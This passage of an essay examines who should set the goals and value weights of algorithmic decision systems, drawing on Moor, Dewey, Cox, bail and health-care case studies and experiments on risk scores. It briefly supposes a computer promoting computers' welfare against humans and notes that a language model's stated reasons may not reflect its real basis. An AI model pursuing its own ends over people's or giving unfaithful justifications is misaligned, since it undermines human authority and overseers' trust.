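Stopping a passenger from taking the wheel is different from stopping a government from taking the cars off the road. Moor holds that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why using it serves their values. They could do little with the answers if nobody could take the computer out of use.

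### Moor's own prohibition

Moor thinks each ban fails because obeying it would sometimes make things worse by our own standards. He proposes to treat computer decisions instrumentally, asking in each situation whether a computer would better promote our goals and values. This approach leads him to accept only one prohibition, by roughly the following argument.

1. People should let a computer make a decision only if that serves their goals and values.
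2. Some goals and values are basic, meaning that there are no further ones by which to judge them.
3. People want computers to work for human ends.
4. A computer with the power to change the basic goals could stop working for those ends.
5. Therefore computers should never decide what the basic goals and values are, or which of them come first.

Moor's basic goals include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth and understanding. He fears a computer that promotes the welfare of computers at the expense of people, or one that takes inconsistency for good reasoning.

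The second premise is why this question differs from the one about cars. Researchers can compare human and computer drivers by counting deaths because everyone already wants fewer of them. If a computer replaced the goal of reducing suffering with the goal of increasing knowledge, it would do badly by the old goal and well by the new one, and researchers would have no neutral measure for choosing between the two goals.

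One basic goal can still give a person reason to reconsider another. A computer might point out that someone who says she cares about all suffering ignores suffering abroad. If she values truth and consistency, she has a reason to listen. She would still make the decision herself, so listening doesn't violate Moor's prohibition, which leaves computers free to criticise people's goals and propose others.

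### Constant goals and changing priorities

Moor thinks we lose very little by his prohibition, because basic goals "remain fairly constant" and people rarely decide to change them. This is plausible for the goals on his list, such as happiness, which few societies have opposed. But societies have changed their minds about whose happiness counts, as they did when they abolished slavery or made cruelty to animals a crime.

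The larger problem is that the prohibition also covers priorities among goals, which vary and which people disagree about. The two bail judges who disagreed about what to do with a 30% risk had the same goals but weighted them differently. Anyone who sets a cut-off for detention has to side with one of them.

This is hard to see in Moor's traffic example because his computers are both faster and safer, whereas real designers have to trade speed against safety. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook observation that a car with a strict goal of safety would never leave the garage. Suppose that slowing a fleet of cars slightly would save 20 lives over a billion journeys and add two minutes to each journey. That is about 1.7 million hours of other people's time for each life saved, taken two minutes at a time. Accident records supply both numbers,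 but we can't tell from them whether the exchange is worth making.

If Moor's prohibition covers every exchange of this kind, it affects nearly all programs that recommend an action rather than only make a prediction. If it covers only broad statements, such as that life matters more than convenience, we lose as little by following it as he says, but a computer may then decide how much more life matters. People should probably set the most important exchange rates themselves and let a computer work out the consequences. This would require much more of them than leaving a few constant goals alone.

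### Aims that change in use

Moor's rule also assumes that people can settle the ends first and hand over the means afterwards. The American philosopher John Dewey denied that the two can be separated so neatly. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he used Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, people taste the meat, and soon they are burning down houses whenever they want pork. The story is absurd because nobody wants pork enough to burn down a house for it. Dewey thought people learn how much they value an aim partly by learning what it takes to achieve it.

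The article *Science and values of administration* (1960) takes a similar view of public officials, and holds that the goals of an action are more or less contained in the action itself. It later denies that any applied science can be neutral about values, and says that practitioners can at most state their goals openly and agree on how much each one counts. If Dewey is right, any such agreement has to be provisional.

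*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2025) uses delivery routes as an example throughout. A person who plans a route by hand tries to keep it short but is unlikely to find the shortest one, so the driver has some room to adapt it. An algorithm with the same aim finds a much shorter route and removes that room. Time that looked unproductive may have been the driver's chance to recover or to consult somebody. The planner may now realise that she never wanted the shortest route if it left the driver no time to rest. She hadn't listed rest among her goals because her earlier routes had allowed for it without her planning it.

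A follower of Hume can reply that her real goal never changed. She always wanted a well-run business with healthy drivers, and she wrongly believed that the shortest routes would give her one. On this view she has corrected a belief, like the man who stops wanting the fruit when he learns how it tastes. Almost any change of aim can be redescribed this way, but only by making the constant goal very vague. "A well-run business" doesn't specify how an algorithm should weigh ten kilometres against a lunch break, and whoever decides that is setting an end as far as the driver is concerned.

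If people are to have authority over ends, they need to do more than give a system one instruction at the start. They have to see what the system does with the instruction and be able to change the instruction. This is a better reason to keep people close to individual cases than the hope that they will catch errors, because a planner who never hears from a driver may not find out that her goal was wrong. But she might need to look at only a sample of routes, and she could learn from them without overriding any.

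### An interest in the ends and a right to set them

Moor's third premise is that we want computers to work for our ends. This shows only that people have an interest in controlling the ends. A factory owner also wants his workers to work for his ends, which explains why he doesn't let them choose what the factory is for, but doesn't show that his purposes are good or that he is entitled to impose them. The premise also doesn't specify who "we" are. The bankers in the EU Policy Lab study who put their company's interests before fairness were also making a computer work for human ends.

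For a strict follower of Hume, humans' claim to set the ends may rest only on their interest in them. If no basic want is more reasonable than another, neither humans nor machines can be right about ends. People then make no mistake in preferring their own ends, but they can't say that a machine with other ends is mistaken either. If some ends really are better than others, an interest is not enough to support the claim, and people would have reason to pay attention to any machine that could tell which were better.

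Moor's remark about the president suggests a stronger argument than his third premise. Many people may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person has the power to make them, and an election gives them that power. A voter who rejects the wiser candidate doesn't lose her vote. In the same way, people might be entitled to choose the ends they live under even if they would choose worse than a machine. This argument from self-government doesn't require humans to be right.

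The argument has consequences that some defenders of human control may not like. It gives authority to the people who live under a decision, so a company that picks a system's goals in private does not satisfy it, even though a human is in charge. It also leaves largely unresolved how to account for animals and people not yet born, who bear the results but have no vote.

A self-governing people can delegate decisions. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates keeps its authority as long as it can take that power back. It could presumably let a machine set some priorities in health spending on the same terms. On this argument, Moor's "never" is too strong. People would lose their authority over ends only if they gave it away for good, or came to depend on the machine so heavily that they could no longer realistically take it back.

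### If the machine is a person

In a footnote, Moor limits his argument to computers that are not persons, to avoid questions of civil rights. He assumes that no single computer he discusses will have a wide enough variety of decision-making abilities, "among other things", to count as a person. Lack of variety is a weaker reason to deny that computers are persons today. Cox, for example, describes current systems as at least appearing to discuss moral questions about as well as a philosophy undergraduate. Moor's assumption would now have to depend mostly on the "other things", which he doesn't list.

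If some machine were a person, wanting it to work for our ends would look like wanting a servant who has no say, and the third premise would need a moral defence that Moor never gives. If that machine promoted the welfare of computers in ways that harmed humans, it would not simply be malfunctioning, because it might be greedy or have a fair complaint.

If a machine were a person, it still would not have the right to set the ends for everybody, because no human being has that right just by being a person. It would have a claim to have its interests counted, and perhaps to share in the decision. Giving each person one vote would be awkward if someone could copy the machine, because a million copies could outvote a city. But the authority version of the argument would have to refer to "persons" instead of "humans", unless somebody could explain why belonging to the human species matters in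 itself.

### Answering for a decision

Another argument for human authority starts from responsibility. Bellenguez and colleagues, who study how analysts help organisations make decisions, define being responsible as having to answer for a decision, whether by justifying it, amending it or bearing the consequences. Only someone who is at least partly autonomous and acts voluntarily and consciously can do this. An algorithm meets none of these conditions, so it can't be responsible for a decision, however much it helps. Moor makes the same point when he says that one cannot sue a computer.

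The argument needs one more premise to support the authority version, namely that whoever must answer for a decision should also set its aim. This premise is somewhat persuasive because it seems unfair to make a caseworker defend a goal she had no part in choosing, and dangerous to let anything choose a goal if nobody can hold it accountable.

Moor describes how people escape accountability by attributing their own choices to a machine. A company announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only listed the 20% of employees with the least seniority. A manager chose both the percentage and the seniority criterion. If employees believe the announcement, they won't ask her to defend either choice.

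Analysts and decision-makers may also each leave a difficult question to the other, so that neither takes responsibility for it. According to Bellenguez and colleagues, analysts write general rules before anyone uses the algorithm and can't foresee every situation, while decision-makers know the exceptions from experience. The paper retells a case from Russell Ackoff in which workers rejected a scheme that analysts had designed to reward them with money, then accepted one that rewarded them with free time. The analysts had set an end without noticing, because they had thought of compensation only as money.

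An agent may not need to be conscious to be answerable. Courts hold companies responsible even though a company has no consciousness of its own, although it does act through conscious people. But the argument's weakest point is the added premise that whoever answers for a decision should set its aim. A dog's owner pays for a bite without having chosen what the dog wanted. A judge answers for how she applies a law whose purpose the legislature set. A city could likewise appoint an official to answer for the results of letting a machine choose the balance between liberty and safety.

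The best reply is that accepting liability for a decision does not justify it. A man whom the city jailed needlessly can ask why it gave his liberty so little weight. An official who says "The machine chose that weight, and I am liable for it" hasn't answered him. She can answer only if she has examined the weight and is prepared to defend it, and by then she has adopted it as her own. The responsibility argument therefore requires a person to understand and adopt the aim, but a machine can suggest it.

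If humans set the ends by approving what a machine proposes, the argument is vulnerable to some of the evidence on reliability. In experiments that Green cites, people gave risk more weight after seeing a risk assessment. An official who has to approve a machine's priorities may similarly come to adopt them, and then defend them sincerely. Approval lets humans set the ends only if they can disagree with the machine, and nothing in the experiments on reviewers suggests that this is easy.

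### Uncertainty about what is right

Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, defends a human role on the ground that people often don't know what "better" is. She is responding to the view that nobody has a right to a *human* decision, only to a better one, whether a human or a machine makes it. A person who has all the facts can still be unsure what she ought to do, which Cox calls normative uncertainty. A group may have this problem even when its members agree, and a programmer may have it even when a machine does exactly what he tells it.

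Cox uses two cases to argue that it is a mistake to build a machine in the usual way, by picking the most plausible goal or set of rules and programming that. Both cases concern an imaginary robot judge and two theories of how a judge ought to rule.

In the first, the robot's designers think it at least 51% likely that the first theory is correct and at most 49% likely that the second is. Suppose the first theory permits a ruling for either side, while the second requires one for the plaintiff. Ruling for the plaintiff is right whichever theory is true. A robot that follows only the first theory may rule for the defendant, taking up to a 49% risk of doing wrong for no benefit.

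In the second case, the designers are 90% confident in a theory that makes ruling for the plaintiff a minor mistake. The other theory, which has a 10% chance of being correct, makes ruling for the defendant a huge one. If the minor mistake counts as 1 and the huge one as 50, the expected severity of the mistake is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 when ruling for the plaintiff and 0.1 × 50 = 5 when ruling for the defendant. The robot will still rule for the defendant, because its designers programmed it with only the likelier theory.

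The sum in the second case works only if both theories measure mistakes on the same scale. Cox acknowledges that they may not, and that nobody has worked out how to compare them. The first case doesn't depend on a common scale.

A fixed objective also makes it harder to respond to a person whose situation raises doubts about that objective. Suppose a bail program counts only missed court dates and new arrests, and a defendant is the only carer for a disabled child. The designers thought family duties shouldn't matter, but they weren't sure. A judge who shared their doubts and was legally free to act on them could give the child some weight, but the program can't, because its designers left their doubts out of it.

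Cox concludes that the useful question is how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. A person can follow a weekly meal plan, for example, or order each dish as they go. She favours deciding a lot in advance for driving, because there is no time to deliberate on the road and human drivers already rely on rules such as not swerving for squirrels. That rule doesn't work for kangaroos, but it may still be worth having where squirrels are common. She sees more reason for courts to decide narrowly and leave room for second thoughts, because they exist partly to confront hard cases.

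The argument supports keeping ends open to revision, which is not quite the same as leaving them to humans. A judge who must detain everyone whose risk is above 50% is as bound by a fixed objective as any program, and a developer can change a program's objective in an update. Judges may also be certain when they should have doubts.

The most serious objection, which Cox discusses at length, is that engineers can build machines that don't treat the goal as known. Russell and Norvig describe "assistance games", in which a machine tries to achieve a person's objective while starting out uncertain what it is. The machine's solutions include acting cautiously and asking the person questions. Such a machine doesn't settle everything in advance, so the case against fixed objectives doesn't apply to it in the same way. Cox accepts that such machines might be suitable even for courts, as long as they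 remain in conversation with humans.

The machine in an assistance game is uncertain about what the person wants, but Cox's problem is that the person may not know what she ought to want. Engineers usually infer her objective from her choices, and people often choose things they don't endorse (Cox mentions her own weekly screen-time reports). The design also takes human authority for granted, since it treats the person's objective as the one to achieve. A machine can ask a legislature how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. If the legislators don't know, the machine can wait, but a judge still has to decide whether to detain the defendant.

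## Who sets the ends in a working system

Moor concluded that people should keep the choice of basic goals for themselves, but "people" could mean anyone from the legislature that passes a bail law to the clerk who enters a defendant's age. Someone who reviews individual cases seldom has much say over the goals. By the time a judge sees a 30% risk score, other people have decided which outcome the program predicts and how high a score must be before it recommends detention.

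### Strategic and practical decision-makers

Tschiatschek and colleagues distinguish the strategic decision-maker, the person or body that introduces a system, from the practical decision-maker, who reviews its recommendations and decides each case. In their employment example, the strategic decision-makers are the officials who want to reduce unemployment, and the practical decision-makers are caseworkers in local offices.

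The strategic decision-maker looks for the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ with the highest value of

$$F(\mathcal{A}) = g(\mathcal{A}) + \sum_m w_m\,\rho_m(\mathcal{A}).$$

Here $g$ measures the main objective, such as the number of people who find work. Each $\rho_m$ is a statistic about society that the officials also care about, such as the gap between men's and women's employment rates, and $w_m$ is the weight they give it. Suppose one algorithm gets 600 people into work and leaves a gap of 10 percentage points, while another gets 570 into work and leaves a gap of 4. The officials have to decide for themselves how many jobs they would give up to close the gap by one point, and the second algorithm is better only if that number is more than five.

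A caseworker who can override any recommendation can also undo the officials' weights. Tschiatschek and colleagues illustrate this with a public dataset on Boston-area housing. They trained models to predict whether house prices in an area were above the median, and penalised them for unequal results on two sensitive features, the share of Black residents and the property tax rate. Many different pairs of weights produced decisions that differed in at most 1% of cases. A reviewer who overrides one recommendation in a hundred could therefore make the system behave as if somebody had chosen other weights. But if very different weights change only about five decisions in 506, the officials have not lost much in this example.

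In another test, simulated reviewers corrected some of the model's decisions to match the recorded outcomes. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but the measure of inequality for the share of Black residents rose from 6.65 to 7.99. The reviewers corrected real errors, but this moved the system away from its intended values because the historical data contained the inequality that the penalty was supposed to reduce. The rise in inequality is probably not statistically significant, and an accuracy of 45% is worse than tossing a coin, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

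A reviewer may be reliable, overriding mostly when the prediction is wrong, and still work against the ends that the system serves. She also sees only her own cases, so she may miss disparities across offices. If one office funds training for half of its applicants, most of them women, and another funds a tenth of its applicants, most of them men, each office can treat men and women equally while women in the region get far more places. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers up-to-date statistics on decisions across all offices.

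One view is that only the strategic decision-maker should have the power to choose long-term goals. The argument from self-government supports this if the decision-maker is an elected council or answers to one. But a software company may have chosen the goals before the council saw the product.

### Predicting cost in place of need

In a well-known American case, several groups set a system's ends without any of them announcing a choice. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

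The researchers had records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider whether they would benefit.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients had less access to care. As a rough comparison, white patients across the whole sample averaged $7,540 in annual costs and 1.20 active illnesses, or about $6,300 per illness, while Black patients averaged $8,442 and 1.90, or about $4,400 per illness. A program that ranks people by cost will therefore tend to place a Black patient below an equally ill white one. Obermeyer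 and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A doctor who checked the program's predictions against later bills could have found them accurate. She might still have noticed that a patient was sicker than his score suggested, but the hospital asked her only about patients above the 55th percentile. So the developers decided what to predict, the hospital decided where to draw the lines, and the doctors could apply their own idea of need only to the patients in between.

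A follower of Hume could call this a mistake about means, and would probably be partly right, since the developers wanted to find need and wrongly believed that cost would reveal it. But these care programs are also meant to save money, and cost is a sensible thing to predict for that purpose. While a single number seemed to serve both aims, nobody had to decide which came first. Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients, but someone with a milder illness that responds well to treatment might benefit more.

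Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, as when "need becomes a predicted cost". Ji also criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system and neglecting the person it affects. The paper offers no new data, but the hospital case supports its argument. A patient could ask the hospital to correct a missing diagnosis, but if the program had correctly predicted that she would cost little, she would have had no error to report. Her complaint would have been about the choice of cost as the target.

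Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could see the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called on manufacturers to audit their products before using them on real patients. By then, his team was working with the developer to address the bias.

### The value judgement in a threshold

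Once a program predicts the right outcome, someone still has to choose the score at which it recommends action. Let $r$ be the risk, $C_{fp}$ the cost of a false alarm (acting when nothing would have gone wrong) and $C_{fn}$ the cost of a missed case (failing to act when something does go wrong). Acting has an expected cost of $(1-r)C_{fp}$, and not acting has an expected cost of $r\,C_{fn}$. Acting is better when

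$$r\,C_{fn} > (1-r)\,C_{fp},$$

which means that the risk must be higher than the threshold

$$t = \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}.$$

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold for recommending detention is $t = 1/(1+9) = 0.1$. If they are equally bad, $t = 0.5$. A program with the first threshold will recommend detaining a man with a 30% risk, and a program with the second will recommend releasing him, even though both estimate his risk to be the same.

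The calculation also works backwards from a threshold $t$, since dividing $1-t$ by $t$ gives the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed case. A court that adopts a threshold of 30% because it sounds moderate is treating one new arrest as about 2.3 times as bad as one needless detention, whether or not anyone on the committee would have stated that ratio.

The formula also treats jailing a man who would have been arrested again as harmless, a value judgement that is easier to overlook. The earlier calculation for the two judges did count the harm of jail in that case. For the judge who thought the crime five times as bad as the detention, it gave a threshold of one in five, or 20%. Leaving out that harm lowers her threshold to one in six, or about 17%. A defendant with an 18% risk would then go to jail because the designers decided that detention does no harm to people who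 would have been arrested again.

The hospital's 97th percentile threshold fixes how many people get help instead of how ill they must be. If an epidemic made everybody sicker, the program would still select the top 3%. The person who sets the threshold is mainly deciding how much to spend, and may see this as a budget decision unrelated to how bad it is to miss a sick patient.

### Whether a risk score changes what people weigh

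A reviewer can reject the threshold and use her own, unless the score also changes how she weighs risk. Green cites the earlier experiments with judges and law students, which suggested that it does. In one, when 83 law students saw a risk assessment, they gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. In another, 340 judges who saw one became more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

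Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that neither result shows whether the participants started to care more about risk or cared as much as before but changed their estimate of it. Telling these apart requires knowing how risky the participants thought each defendant was.

Green and Chen used separate groups to estimate risks and make decisions, because asking the decision-makers about risk would make them think about it and spoil the experiment. They recruited Americans online, and 2,140 passed the checks. About half dealt with bail and the others with government home-improvement loans meant to help people on low incomes. Within each setting, a quarter of the participants estimated risks and three-quarters made decisions. Half of each group saw a risk score, given as a percentage with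 no recommendation.

Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40% on average, and people with it put the risk at 50%. Some extra detentions in the second group would be expected. Their decisions should be compared with decisions about defendants whose risk people without the score also put at 50%. If people who see the score detain more often at the same perceived risk, they are giving that risk more weight.

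In the bail setting, participants who saw the score responded more strongly to increases in perceived risk. Green and Chen estimate that this change increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%, compared with a case in which the score changed only people's predictions of risk. In the loan setting, participants who saw the score became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. The scores made people's predictions more accurate in both settings, but the change in how people weighed risk worked against that benefit.

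The loan result is more convincing than the bail result, which could arise without any change in values because the researchers had to use an average risk estimate for each defendant. Suppose everyone detains a defendant when they think the risk is above 50%. Without a score, estimates for one defendant average 60% but vary so widely that only 70 people in 100 put his risk above 50%. With a score, nearly everyone's estimate is close to 60%, so nearly everyone detains him. For a defendant with an average of 40%, the same narrowing would reduce detentions. People would look more sensitive to risk, although their estimates had only become more alike. This narrowing can't explain why participants rejected more loans at every level of risk.

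The participants were also laypeople who knew that no real defendant or applicant depended on them. The experiment doesn't show which weighting is better. Greater attention to risk might be an improvement in the mid-Atlantic city where the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but extra caution defeats the purpose of a loan program for people whom banks turn away. Green and Chen object in both cases because the score would change public policy without anyone having debated or voted on the change.

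Evidence from real offices is more mixed. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If caseworkers don't discuss a mid-range score, it probably has little effect on how they balance a child's safety against a family's privacy, though transcripts can't rule out an unspoken influence. An extreme score may still outweigh every other consideration in the cases where the office is most likely to intervene.

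### When departing from a recommendation is costly

Green and Chen's participants saw only a number, not a recommendation. A recommendation gives a reviewer another reason to follow it, because she may suffer if she departs from it and is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modeled this situation mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*.

In their model, the designer of the algorithm and the judge agree about how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge also has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court. If she releases someone against a recommendation to detain and he is arrested again, she suffers an additional personal cost, $\Delta$. Her threshold for detention then falls from $t$ to

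$$t_{\text{detain}} = \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}+\Delta}.$$

A judge who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, and gives each a weight of 1, detains anyone whose risk is above 50% when she has no recommendation. If $\Delta$ is 2, a recommendation to detain lowers her threshold to 25%. If she then concludes from everything she knows, including the recommendation, that a man's risk is 30%, she detains him, though she would have released him if the program had given no recommendation. If she detains 100 such defendants, she jails 70 people needlessly to prevent 30 new arrests, which is a bad result by her own standard.

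The extra penalty has no effect when the judge is certain what a defendant will do, since she then expects no mistake. It matters most in doubtful cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a higher personal penalty makes her follow recommendations at least as often and never improves the outcome for the public, as long as she and the designer share goals. In some cases the public would be better off if she received no recommendation, because fear of departing from one stops her from using what she learned in court.

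They give two sources for the penalty of departing from a recommendation, the first of which is institutional. A doctor who departs from a recommended procedure and harms a patient may have to defend herself in a malpractice case, and a manager who hires someone against an algorithm's advice will find a bad hire harder to explain. Needless detentions and rejections of good applicants draw less blame because they seldom come to light.

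The other source is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The judge may treat the recommended action as her starting point and feel any harm from departing from it as a loss. If losses count three times as much as gains, a missed case she would normally weigh at 1 will weigh 3, so $\Delta$ is 2 and her threshold is again 25%. She could react this way even if nobody reviewed her decisions.

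McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers give the more frightening recommendation less often, add a "don't know" answer, or withhold scores in the middle of the range. Withholding scores gives the judge less information but lets her use her own knowledge freely. The child welfare transcripts suggest that some offices might lose little by this, since the caseworkers were already ignoring middling scores.

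Pressure to follow recommendations can also help a strategic decision-maker whose reviewers don't share its values. Suppose a city treats both mistakes as equally bad, but one of its judges thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a needless detention. Her threshold for detention is then 1/(1+4), or 20%. If she faced an extra penalty of 3 for needlessly detaining someone against a recommendation to release, her threshold would rise to (1+3)/(1+4+3), or 50%, which is the city's own threshold. Because needless detentions are hard to observe, the city would probably have to penalize the override itself, for instance by requiring a written explanation. The same pressure would make her less willing to act on what she learns in court, so the city would gain control over the values partly by weakening its safeguard against errors.

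### Changed beliefs, changed values and fear of blame

A recommendation can thus lead a judge to detain someone for three different reasons.

| What changed | The judge's view of the case | How a researcher could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief | He is more dangerous than she thought | Her estimate of his risk goes up |
| Her values | His risk is the same, but it now seems enough to justify jail | She would also choose a lower threshold for other judges |
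| Her fear of blame | He should go home, but releasing him could damage her career | She would release him if nobody could trace the decision to her |

If the program changed a judge's beliefs, that may be what the court wanted. If the judge fears blame, the court needs to change how it treats judges whose reasonable decisions turn out badly. If the program changed her values, the problem is harder to deal with, because she may sincerely defend her new threshold without knowing that the program influenced it.

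Fear of blame, Albright's explanation for the Kentucky bail decisions, fits them better than a changed belief does, because the prediction was the same with and without a recommendation. Green and Chen's participants had no careers at stake and received a fixed payment, so fear of blame can hardly explain why they rejected more loans. A change in what they valued, or at least in what they paid attention to, is more plausible.

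A language model could affect all three at once. Its output might include a summary that makes a defendant seem dangerous, an argument that public safety should come first, and a written recommendation that a judge would have to give reasons for ignoring. The experiments with numerical scores don't show how far such moral advice would change anyone's judgment. The effects would also be harder to separate, because a purely moral question involves no estimate of risk that researchers could hold constant. They could still separate the influence of the argument from that of its source by asking people for a judgment before and after the advice, and giving others the same argument under a human adviser's name. But a changed judgment would not prove that anything had gone wrong, since people sometimes change their moral views because they have heard a good argument.

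### Considerations that are hard to count

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi argue that algorithms shift attention towards whatever can be quantified. A sentencing judge has to consider how likely a man is to reoffend, what he deserves, and how much, if at all, his future behaviour should count in his punishment. A program can supply a number only for the first. Lawyers and judges may debate whether the number is accurate and forget to ask how much weight it should have.

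Solove and Matsumi add that departing from the algorithm's number will probably take courage and a long justification, while accepting it can appear scientific. Warnings may not help. In a study they cite by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, participants received the cautions about COMPAS that the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires for sentencing judges, but the cautions had no significant effect on their decisions.

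Part of the argument depends on what reviewers do, and they don't always follow the score. The caseworkers who ignored middling scores evidently had other factors to discuss. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges were less willing to accept harsh recommendations for young defendants and lenient ones for older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges were following a long-standing custom of showing mercy to the young. If so, they continued to apply a value that the program had left out. As predictions of crime, those overrides may have been mistakes, since a young defendant can deserve mercy and still be likely to reoffend.

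Solove and Matsumi don't fully answer one argument for using numbers. Judges were trading liberty against safety long before they had risk scores, usually without saying how much weight they gave each. Anyone who sets a threshold in a program must choose a figure, and other people can then work out what it implies and object to it. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program whose target was a definite quantity, so they could show that it used cost in place of need. The same bias would have been harder to find and correct if a hundred doctors had each favoured patients who already used a lot of care.

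This reply works only if the people affected can see the target and the threshold and have some way to change them. The kind of institutional oversight Green proposes would give them that opportunity before an agency starts using the system. Even so, a public debate would probably have better figures for new arrests than for the harm of a month in jail. An agency could estimate some of that harm, such as lost jobs and homes, and publish the estimates beside the risk scores. People would still discuss other harms, such as what a child loses while a parent is in jail, only if somebody raised them.

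## Whether a machine could judge what is better

A bail program does not account for what a child loses while a parent is in jail unless its designers include that loss. According to the ability version of the ends claim, no machine could weigh the loss properly, whatever its designers included, because only humans are able to judge what is better. Discovering a machine that judged well would refute this version, but not necessarily the authority version.

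### What "only humans can judge" might mean

Suppose a language model reads the file of a defendant who is the only carer for a disabled child. It recommends release and adds a paragraph about what the child would lose if the man went to jail. On the verdict reading, the claim that only humans can judge such a case means that the model's recommendations would be bad, or at least bad more often than a good judge's. On the understanding reading, its recommendations could be right every time, but the model would not understand what makes them right. On the standing reading, even a machine that understood would be in no position to judge the man, because it has no liberty or children to lose and will never be a defendant.

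Researchers can test the verdict reading if people agree on what a good verdict is. The understanding reading depends on what understanding is, which test results alone may not settle. The standing reading is only loosely about ability. A referee shouldn't referee a match if his son plays for one of the teams, even if he can spot fouls as well as anybody.

If machines gave better verdicts, a court that excluded them because they lacked understanding or standing would be accepting worse verdicts for the sake of something else, and it would owe defendants an explanation of what that was.

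### Weizenbaum's outsider

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argues that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human concerns. Moor quotes him as calling it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum compares computers to people who try to settle another culture's affairs on grounds that don't fit it. He allows that computers may sometimes reach "correct" decisions in courts or psychiatry, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", so his objection doesn't depend on their decisions being wrong.

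Moor replies that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat the sick better than anyone in an isolated tribe, and a computer that has never had an infection can be good at choosing antibiotics. Moor also finds the word "bases" ambiguous, since it could mean the computer's internal workings or the reasons it can give. He does not count different workings as an objection, because a computer that outdid people would very likely work differently from them. To object to the computer's reasons, Weizenbaum would have to show that they must always be bad, and Moor thinks we can find out how good they are only by examining them.

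The doctor is a weaker example than Moor needs. He doesn't know the tribe's customs, but he knows what pain is, and he wants his patients to recover, as they do. A computer might not know what pain is. That hardly matters for choosing an antibiotic, because the goal is already fixed, but it could matter for deciding whether a painful treatment is worth a few more months of life. Moor could answer that people also judge many things they have never experienced. A childless judge learns how separation affects a family from what parents and children say about it, and a language model has learned from far more such testimony than any judge has read.

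### Clear and fuzzy standards

Moor would judge a computer's competence by its record of decisions and the justifications it offers. Which matters more depends on the task. Standards are clear when anyone can classify each decision as correct or incorrect. If a gambler picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether he can explain how. Standards are fuzzy when some decisions, such as which career to pursue, are difficult to classify. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can read her reasons for each one.

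Moor's example of a computer that offered reasons is MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It asked about test results and allergies, applied more than 200 rules, and could explain how it had reached its conclusion. Experts disagreed about some of the treatments, so no one could mark every answer right or wrong. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its advice acceptable in 75% of cases.

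A bail decision has a clear standard for predicting new arrests but only a fuzzy one for weighing the defendant's liberty. Even a perfect record of predicting arrests would give no grounds to trust a program to weigh liberty, and Moor would want to read its reasons for that judgment.

A machine's stated reasons are harder to use as evidence today than they were with MYCIN. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules as its recommendations, so a doctor who read them could see how it had reached its decision. A language model writes its justification as further text, and those reasons may not be what led to its verdict. People also invent reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. The model's argument may still be sound, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will decide the next case.

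Someone also has to grade the reasons a machine gives. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) propose five criteria for language models: the quality of the analysis, the breadth of the ethical considerations, the depth of the explanation, consistency, and decisiveness. A careless answer would score badly on these criteria, but a thorough and confident defence of a terrible act could score well on most of them.

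Comparing a machine's verdicts with people's has a different limitation, because a machine that judged better than people would fail the test wherever it improved on them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers mostly test whether a model matches human judgments. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from one ethicist, who rated the options in each case against four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and marked the right option. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it would approximate one person's opinions.

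### Language models compared with students and an ethicist

Several experiments need no answer key because they ask people to compare human and machine answers without knowing which is which. In an early one, *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people each read a question from an advice column and two replies, one by the columnist and one by ChatGPT. The participants found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic.

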